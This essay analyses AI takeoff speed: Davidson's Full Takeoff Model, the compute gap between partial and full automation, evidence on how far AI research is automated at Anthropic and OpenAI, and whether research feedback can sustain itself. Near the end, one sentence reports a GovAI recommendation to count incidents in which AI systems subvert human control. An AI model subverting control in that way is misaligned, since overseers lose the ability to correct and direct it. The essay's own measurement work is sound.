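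In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets somewhat lower compute thresholds for software and hardware research than for the economy as a whole. He suggests that by the time AI can readily automate 20% of economic tasks, it may already have automated 40% of research tasks. If the share of economic tasks automated rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, from 20% at 10^32 FLOP to 100% at 10^36, then research reaches the same share with ten times less compute. By his formula for uplift, research output at the start of takeoff is then 1.7 to 4.6 times what people could produce alone, compared with 1.25 to 2 times if research had no lead.

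Allowing for this possibility cut the median takeoff time in his simulations from about four years to about three. He ranks the ease of automating research fifth among the parameters that affect takeoff speed, with the compute needed for AGI and the size of the gap at the top.

### Why takeoff looks slower in research

In Davidson's simulations, research tasks typically take longer to go from 20% to 100% automation than tasks in the general economy, which seems to contradict this. The median time is 4.3 years for research tasks and 2.9 years for the general economy. With a much lower compute requirement for AGI, the medians are 3.7 and 1.7 years.

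This is because the two periods start at different times. AI has hardly begun to speed up progress when it has automated 20% of research tasks. Davidson explains that by the time it reaches 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may already have automated most research tasks, so effective compute is growing much faster. The table illustrates this with invented crossing times, chosen to match his medians, and a research curve 1 OOM ahead of the economy's.

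| Effective compute (FLOP) | Years to cross | Share of research tasks | Share of economic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 to 10^32 | 1.6 | 20% to 40% | Below 20% |
| 10^32 to 10^33 | 1.2 | 40% to 60% | 20% to 40% |
| 10^33 to 10^34 | 0.9 | 60% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 10^34 to 10^35 | 0.6 | 80% to 100% | 60% to 80% |
| 10^35 to 10^36 | 0.2 | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| **Years from 20% to 100%** | | **4.3** | **2.9** |

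The research and economy curves both cover 4 OOMs. Research takes longer because its takeoff includes the slow first stretch, while the economy's includes the fast last one. The 4.3 years therefore don't mean that research is harder to automate, and AI finishes automating it before the economy. Anyone who watched only the wider economy would notice takeoff 1.6 years late.

### Reasons to expect research first

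Much of software research happens in files that AI can read and change, and a researcher can often test an idea on a small model within hours. Developers can therefore train AI on this work by trial and error, which is much harder for work such as negotiating contracts.

Companies can also put AI to use sooner in research. Davidson doesn't expect large delays in AI research or chip production, because fewer regulations apply and there are no wary customers to object. Anthropic's staff can use models before the company launches them, and The Indian Express reports that unreleased internal models were behind the company's recent acceleration.

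AI companies have a strong incentive to spend on automating AI research. The Full Takeoff Model assumes that once the world recognises AI's potential, the share of global compute that runs AI for software research quickly rises to about 20%. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, the median member would use more than $150,000 of AI and the member at the 90th percentile more than $1.75 million.

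### Reasons to doubt it

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that researchers' jobs are harder to automate than they look. Besides reasoning, most of a researcher's tasks require acting independently, handling images and other kinds of data, and staying coherent over long stretches of work. An AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, and automating those would be worth more in total than automating research.

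This is a good argument about the top of the research curve, but research could still be ahead of the economy at lower levels of automation. Suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks at 10^31 FLOP but can't do all of them until 10^36, when it can also do all tasks in the economy. Research is then 16 percentage points ahead at 10^32 and only 4 points ahead at 10^35. AI would still speed up its own development early in takeoff, but it would never do all of the research while doing only part of everything else.

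Epoch AI also argues that companies have less reason to automate research because most of its benefits go to others. That may be true of research in general, but OpenAI's spending suggests that AI companies expect to keep enough of the benefit to justify the cost.

Judgement is a more serious obstacle. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what agents write is high-level planning. AI Futures Project's model treats research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, separately from coding, and its developers estimate that top and median human taste differ by a factor of about four. The project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on taste. But the tasks had verifiable answers, and much of a researcher's judgement concerns questions that nobody can settle for months.

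People also have to check what AI produces. According to The Next Web, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. If reviewing used to take a tenth of a team's time and AI made everything else instant, the team could work at most ten times as fast.

Experiments need chips as well as ideas. In August, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model only in high-security environments. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using more chips for other models. OpenAI interprets this to mean that researchers will always find another use for compute, which suggests that they have more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

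A shortage of chips slows research without changing the share of it that AI can do. Davidson's model treats compute for experiments as the software counterpart of machines and equipment, which AI labour can't replace. He guesses, without much evidence, that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise GDP about 6-fold and progress in hardware research about 100-fold. If so, physical limits would hold back research less than the rest of the economy.

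### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The most direct evidence on the share of AI research that is automated is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Favaro and Wright reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's model development work in August, up from under 1% in February, based on 378 categories of work weighted by staff time. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

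Anthropic used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each category. AI raters can be too lenient. In a Center for AI Safety test, an AI judge passed two to three times as many freelance projects as human judges did. If Anthropic's ratings were too high by the same factor, the true share would be roughly 9% to 13%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that Anthropic published only aggregate shares. Without the list of tasks and the rating for each one, outsiders can't check the ratings.

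The weights also differ from those in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which weights tasks by pay rather than staff time. If the work Claude leads pays two-thirds of the average wage, its 26% share of staff time is only 17% of pay.

Another problem with weighting tasks by staff time is that automation changes how staff spend it. Suppose Claude takes over tasks that used to fill 26 of every 100 staff hours, and supervising it takes a fifth as long. Staff now spend 5.2 hours on those tasks and 74 on the rest. Weighting by the new hours cuts Claude's share from 26% to less than 7%, although it does the same work. A rise in the index therefore means little unless Anthropic keeps the weights fixed.

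In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. Davidson's formulas convert an uplift of 1.8 into an automation share between 18% and 44%. Anthropic's 26% falls within that range, which provides a partial check on its figure.

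The agreement is weak support because METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 means the share could be anywhere from 7% to 62%. The calculation also assumes that faster progress on benchmarks means proportionally more research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting, not through fully autonomous contributions, so much of the speed-up comes from work that Claude helps with but doesn't lead.

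Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, employees said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, which would mean AI had automated 56% to 92% of their work. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and how they were framed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

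### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It uses the term for AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Agents do a lot of work but need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, and a task that takes a few days is several times longer than these. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim because its definition includes human direction, but a system that needs directing doesn't meet takeoff models' standard for automation.

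OpenAI also reports that its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This doesn't mean that agents do 76% (3.1 ÷ 4.1) of the research, because an agent may spend hours on an attempt that fails, and several agents may try the same thing. OpenAI cautions that research overall probably won't speed up as much as such measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time.

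Several OpenAI teams have had fewer visitors this year to the office hours where they help colleagues fix experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels have also declined. So agents have taken over part of the troubleshooting, which is a real research task, but OpenAI doesn't say how much staff time it took up.

### Two rejected papers

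In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

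Using unpublished work was a good choice, because the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. But two projects are too few to show how often agents would succeed. If agents could produce acceptable research 30% of the time, they would still fail at both projects in about half of such trials (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The trial is good evidence that agents of mid-2026 couldn't reliably do a whole research project, though developers have released stronger models since.

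The result also doesn't contradict Anthropic's index. If engineering took 70% of the hours in such a project and an agent did all of it, a measure based on hours would record 70% automation even though nobody accepted the paper. Davidson's method would also include the engineering, because it counts each small task. The 70% matters for takeoff if a person can supply the missing judgement, because the same researcher could then run more than three projects in the time one used to take.

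### Can a forecaster place these shares on a curve?

To plot a measured share on a model's automation curve, a forecaster needs a share that matches the model's definition and an estimate of the effective compute behind the AI. Anthropic's index covers all of the company's work on developing models but leaves out chip design, which Davidson's research share includes. AI Futures Project's curve covers only coding. OpenAI hasn't published a share.

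The index has also risen too quickly to give a believable slope. Its increase from 1% to 26% in six months multiplied the ratio of automated to unautomated work by 35. On a logistic curve, another six months at that pace would take the share to 92% by February 2027. In Kwa's calculation from uplift, the ratio grows at least 2.4-fold in a year, and in Kokotajlo's it grows about 5-fold.

METR's simpler model started from a guess that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research by January 2026, but Anthropic's index was below 1% a month later. Both figures could be reasonable, because the index probably counts work only once Claude leads it, and an AI that halves the time a task takes speeds up research without leading the task. The index jumped when models became good enough to lead many of the tasks they had been assisting with, but the speed of research may not have jumped with it.

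AI revenue, roughly corrected for price, suggests that AI has automated 0.4% to 3.6% of cognitive work across the economy. If research is at 26% and both curves have the default shape in Davidson's code, research is about 2 OOMs ahead, roughly twice the lead in his example of 40% and 20%. The true lead is probably smaller, because revenue misses work that AI could do but nobody has yet paid it to do, and Anthropic's figure comes from a company that adopts its own models before anyone else can. The evidence suggests that research is ahead, but the size of the lead is still mostly a guess.

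### What independent measurement would need

According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The report also warns that outsiders may find it hard to detect an extreme acceleration in advance, or to rule one out.

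Companies would have to use the same list of tasks before anyone could compare how far they have automated AI research. Epoch AI has proposed an equivalent of O*NET for AI research, which researchers could use to run surveys and sort records of AI use. OpenAI already sorts its agents' output into phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Anthropic uses its own 378 categories, so nobody can compare the two companies' results. Epoch AI acknowledges that a common list alone wouldn't be enough to forecast automation.

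Someone other than the developer would also have to rate the tasks. An auditor could estimate a share of 26% to within about 5 percentage points by drawing only 300 tasks at random, in proportion to staff time, and having people rate them. Repeating this with the same staff-time weights for each new generation of models would produce the time series that takeoff models lack.

Some useful measures don't require a list of tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from GovAI, recommends that companies and third parties track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. The capital share should rise if AI is replacing researchers' labour, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments, so the measure works best alongside records of researchers' time. The paper also recommends counting incidents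 in which AI systems subvert human control, since automation matters for safety as well as speed.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how far outside access can currently go. METR had about 11 weeks with internal data and staff, but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and its own researchers disagreed about parts of the analysis. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

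Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable for training methods, but it applies less to a list of rated task categories, which would reveal little about how to train a better model. Effective compute is harder to disclose because it depends on the algorithmic improvements that companies want to hide. An auditor could instead publish how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate one generation of models from the next. A forecaster could use those figures to work out the slope of the research curve without learning how the company achieved the gains.

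## How quickly is the gap crossed once progress accelerates?

If AI takes over much of AI research early in takeoff, the later part of the gap takes far less time to cross than the earlier part. How much time AI saves depends on how fast effective compute would have grown if AI never helped with research, and on how much of that growth comes from research.

### Crossing the gap without AI's help

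Davidson estimates that a 4-OOM gap would take about eight years to cross on human effort alone. He expects world spending on AI chips to double about every three years, FLOP per dollar to double about every three years at first, and software quality to double about every 2.2 years. Together these add about 0.34 OOMs a year, and he works with 0.4 because he expects hardware progress to speed up later. The one-time gain from claiming a larger share of the world's chips covers 1 OOM. The other 3 OOMs take 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 years, which he rounds up. Over the whole gap, effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 OOMs a year.

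Effective compute has recently grown much faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3- to 6-fold a year, effective compute grows by 1.2 to 1.5 OOMs a year, and a 4-OOM gap takes 2.7 to 3.4 years to cross.

These inputs are uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models and 10-fold a year for the whole of AI development. If compute still grows 5-fold a year, crossing the gap takes 3.6 years at the first rate and 2.4 years at the second. Developers have also disclosed little about the size of their training runs since 2024.

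A larger uncertainty is whether spending can keep rising at this pace. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of Davidson's framework, attributes only about 0.1 OOMs a year of past growth to cheaper chips. If compute keeps growing 5-fold (0.7 OOMs) a year, growth in spending on the largest run has to supply the other 0.6 OOMs. Over 3.4 years, that growth makes the largest run about 100 times as expensive. If a run at the 20% threshold costs $10 billion (an assumed figure), the run that produces AGI costs about $1 trillion, or 1% of world output. Davidson expects spending to stop growing faster than the economy at about that level. Recent growth could therefore last just long enough to cross a gap of 4 OOMs, but probably not one of 6.

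### Adding AI's help with research

By the lower end of Davidson's formula for uplift, AI that can do a share f of research tasks makes research 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. If research is the only source of growth in effective compute, each stretch of the gap takes (1 − f) times as long as it would have taken without AI. The whole crossing then takes

crossing time = gap ÷ growth without AI × average human share of tasks across the gap

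On Davidson's straight line, the human share falls from 80% to zero, so it averages 40%. The crossing therefore takes 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 years. The table breaks this down by order of magnitude (OOM), assuming that research is exactly as easy to automate as other work.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Share AI can do | Average human share | Years without AI's help | Years with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 to 10^33 | 20% to 40% | 70% | 2 | 1.4 |
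| 10^33 to 10^34 | 40% to 60% | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10^34 to 10^35 | 60% to 80% | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10^35 to 10^36 | 80% to 100% | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | **40%** | **8** | **3.2** |

By the time AI can do 60% of tasks, 2.4 of the 3.2 years have passed. It takes over the other 40% in less than ten months.

A curve that rises earlier gives a faster takeoff, because AI does more of the research for more of the crossing. On the logistic curve with a 105% ceiling, the human share averages 33% and the crossing takes 2.6 years. On the power law, the human share averages 18% and the crossing takes 1.4 years, though the power law reaches only 99% automation.

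The straight-line crossing takes one year at the upper end of Davidson's formula, where research runs 1 ÷ (1 − f)^3 times as fast.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes AI speeds up all growth in effective compute, but part of that growth comes from spending. In Davidson's eight-year calculation, about 1.8 of the 4 OOMs come from buying more chips or using a larger share of them for one run. AI that is better at research doesn't directly make a company's budget grow faster. The table compares the simple formula with a version in which half of the growth comes from research and AI speeds up only that half.

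| Curve | AI speeds up all growth | AI speeds up half of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Logistic with a 105% ceiling | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Power law, to 99% | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |

The same correction applies to estimates based on recent growth rates. If compute keeps growing 5-fold a year and AI speeds up only the 3-fold annual progress in algorithms, the straight-line estimate of the crossing time falls from 3.4 years to 1.9.

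A stronger economy can raise spending too, but this effect is small at first. In Davidson's model, if AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster. That adds less than 0.02 orders of magnitude a year.

Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of every project and AI can't shorten the wait, the straight-line crossing takes 4.2 years instead of 3.2, even if AI speeds up everything else. Researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. If ten times as much effort produces only five times as much progress, the crossing takes about four years.

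The formula's most serious omission is that ideas get harder to find. Early improvements are usually the easiest, so each new one takes more work. The formula instead assumes that if research effort rises tenfold and stays there, progress stays ten times as fast. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research produces 1.25 doublings of software quality.

If software has to improve 100-fold during the crossing, he estimates that the total amount of research ever done has to grow about 40-fold. That takes 14.7 years if the total grows by 25% a year on human effort alone. If AI makes each year's research ten times as large from the start, the simple formula gives 1.5 years. Adding up the research year by year gives 6.3 years, because the extra work soon uses up the easier improvements.

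Hardware is easier to improve. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, so a tenfold improvement needs only about 1.6 times as much total research. Better chips take time to reach data centres, though, because manufacturers may have to build or upgrade factories first.

### What the Full Takeoff Model predicts

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates these complications together. With his best-guess inputs, crossing the 4-OOM gap takes about 12 years without automation and about five years with it. The 12-year figure is longer than his eight-year estimate because the model includes more bottlenecks. The simple formula would predict 12 × 0.4, or 4.8 years, with automation.

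The close match is partly luck. In the full model, AI can produce far more than people did on the tasks it takes over, which makes research faster than the simple formula assumes. Diminishing returns and the need for experiments make research slower than the formula assumes, and the two errors roughly cancel.

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, each time drawing every parameter from a range between a slow-takeoff value and a fast-takeoff value, with his best guess in between. The table shows the number of years from 20% to 100% automation in the general economy. The last column gives his own beliefs after he adjusted for factors the model omits.

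| Percentile | AGI needs about 10^36 FLOP (median) | AGI needs about 10^31 FLOP (median) | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |
| 99% | 28 | 20 | |

The first two columns leave out simulations in which AI doesn't reach full automation by 2100. With the higher compute requirement, this removes 10% to 20% of simulations. Progress is slow in those simulations, so the table probably understates how likely long takeoffs are in the model. Davidson also thinks he correlated the parameters too strongly, which exaggerates both the fastest and the slowest results.

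Most takeoffs of under a year happen because the gap is small and developers can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips used for one training run. Even without AI's help, crossing a gap of one order of magnitude then takes only 1.4 years, and any lead in automating research shortens that time further.

In the simulations, progress speeds up very late. The table gives median doubling times at different distances from full automation. The last column converts the first two into OOMs a year, leaving out spending. The conversion is approximate because the medians can come from different runs.

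| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Software quality doubles every | Growth from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 0.2 OOMs a year |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 0.24 OOMs a year |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 OOMs a year |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 2.5 OOMs a year |

In Davidson's model, hardware and software are improving only slightly faster five years before full automation than they were five years earlier, so someone watching only the growth of effective compute would get little warning. World output doubles every 8.4 years with five years to go and every 0.7 years with one year to go. Davidson thinks both growth rates are too fast because the model has no delays in putting AI to use.

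Past progress in board games gives some reason to doubt such short crossings. Davidson cites research by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, showing that AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers. He suggests that investment grew more slowly in those fields and that AI wasn't speeding up its own development. The range from amateur to champion is also wider than the range of people who get paid to play. These replies are reasonable, but he still considers the comparison an important question for further research.

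### Which assumptions matter most

Davidson tested how much each parameter affects takeoff speed by moving it from one end of its range to the other while holding the rest fixed. He ranks the most important as follows:

1. The compute needed to train AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much faster research goes when research effort doubles.
4. How much software improves for each doubling of cumulative research.
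5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than other work.
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far extra thinking time can replace training compute.

The size of the gap ranks second partly because Davidson is so unsure of it. The slides give a median gap of 3.5 OOMs and a median speed of 1.3 OOMs a year, including AI's help, so the crossing takes about three years. At that speed, a gap of 1 to 8 OOMs would take 0.8 to 6.2 years to cross. The median gap would take 7 years to cross at 0.5 OOMs a year and 1.8 years at 2 OOMs a year. Better evidence on the gap would narrow its range and could lower its rank.

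The compute requirement for AGI ranks first because it affects both the size of the gap and how fast it is crossed. A low requirement limits the gap and lets developers reach the 20% threshold sooner, when the largest run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this fraction could grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but that only 1 to 2 OOMs of room would be left by 2030.

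### Why a wider gap can bring AGI sooner

If the compute requirement for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI forward, and we can calculate the size of both effects with the simple formula. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^28 effective FLOP today, AGI needs 10^36, and effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year without AI's help. Suppose also that AI does not help until it reaches the 20% threshold, and then speeds up all growth.

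| Gap | 20% threshold | Years until 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 10^34 | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 10^32 | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 6 OOMs | 10^30 | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

Each extra order of magnitude in the gap lengthens takeoff by 0.8 years but brings AGI forward by 1.2 years. In the Full Takeoff Model, with Davidson's best guesses, AI assistance before AGI brings full automation forward by about six years.

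When AGI arrives depends on why the gap is wider. If a forecaster keeps the 20% threshold at 10^32 and decides that the hardest tasks need 10^38 FLOP instead of 10^36, the gap also grows to 6 OOMs. Takeoff again takes 4.8 years, but AGI arrives after 12.8 years instead of 11.2. A wider gap brings AGI sooner only if the gap is wider because the 20% threshold is lower.

Davidson also concludes that a takeoff lasting decades is unlikely unless AGI is very hard to develop. AI that adds tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy would attract enormous investment and speed up research. Effective compute would then grow so fast that developers would reach any moderate requirement for AGI within about ten years.

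This argument works if compute is the main obstacle, but whatever slows takeoff could also slow research and investment. If the last tasks need data that companies can gather only by recording years of real work, AI might automate a third of the economy and then improve slowly. Investors might lose patience, and AGI might come late even if it required only modest compute. Davidson's model has no separate input for data, so changing the size of the gap doesn't show what would happen in this case.

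### How fast the economy could grow along the way

A takeoff model also needs to estimate how much AI raises output before it can do everything, because some of that output pays for more compute. In *GATE*, growth during automation is between 2 and 20 times the historical rate of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) find in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, world output may grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

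Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth rose so early, since tasks in the model hold each other back. They then added three obstacles: AI companies can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can ever automate, and workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

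These growth rates depend on how quickly automation happens as well as how far it has gone. By Davidson's formula, automating 30% of tasks makes output between 1.4 and 2.9 times as large. That adds about 9 to 31 percentage points to annual growth if it takes four years, but only about 2 to 5 if it takes twenty.

*GATE* forecasts fast growth partly because its idealised planner invests far more than anyone does in reality. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They see the results as a reason to take large accelerations seriously, but they reject high confidence that one will happen.

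The model may also overestimate how long the gap takes to cross, because it can't represent software improving by several orders of magnitude in a year unless the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, above 1,000% a year. If AI research accelerates well before other work, the gap could close faster than one would infer from economic growth.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without being able to keep the acceleration going. Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. In their simplest calibration, such a self-sustaining acceleration happens when a product of three numbers exceeds 1:

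feedback strength = return to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × capability points gained from better algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They also assume that an improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities as much as an equal increase in compute, so a 2.7-fold improvement adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Feedback then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

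They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on engineers' productivity wasn't clearly above zero. Even if AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as one of the company's surveys suggests, the gain is only about 9% per point, or 0.087 in logarithmic terms. The feedback strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

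Feedback of this strength still speeds up progress. Each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large again, and so on. Together, including the original, they total about 2.3 times the original improvement. With a feedback strength of 1 or more, the total would have no limit. Feedback well below that threshold could therefore more than halve the time to cross the gap, provided outside inputs keep growing.

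*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number, comparing the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. Progress can also become self-amplifying before it visibly accelerates. The observed pace of progress is therefore weak evidence of whether it has become self-amplifying.

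The 15% threshold is sensitive to estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year while research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If they improve only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. Research effort has probably also grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow 10-fold a year, the threshold returns to 15%.

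The 9% is also uncertain. It assumes a fourfold uplift, which is probably too high. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 for Anthropic gives only 3% per point. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, which hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of them raised productivity by 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose in a research note, where two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

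An acceleration could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI improves one part of training while another part stays the same. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes about twice as efficient, a gain of 0.3 OOMs. This is less than a tenth of a 4-OOM gap.

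In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. Tripling the recent growth rate of 1.2 OOMs a year would cut the time to cross a 4-OOM gap from 3.4 years to just over one.

Feedback becomes much stronger if AI can do all software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, which economists call a singularity. Bottlenecks between tasks didn't prevent this as long as automation spread fast enough. This is consistent with the finding that feedback is currently too weak, because AI now does only part of software research.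 The simulated singularity also relies on economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research, whereas the 15% threshold covers only feedback through better algorithms.

Tadepalli's separate conditions for self-sustaining progress held in about half of his simulations, so models that start from different data also give different estimates of how close the threshold is. AI developers could test more directly whether they have reached it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive. Measuring that would take a trial with many researchers, because the effect is about the size of the uncertainty in METR's study of software developers.
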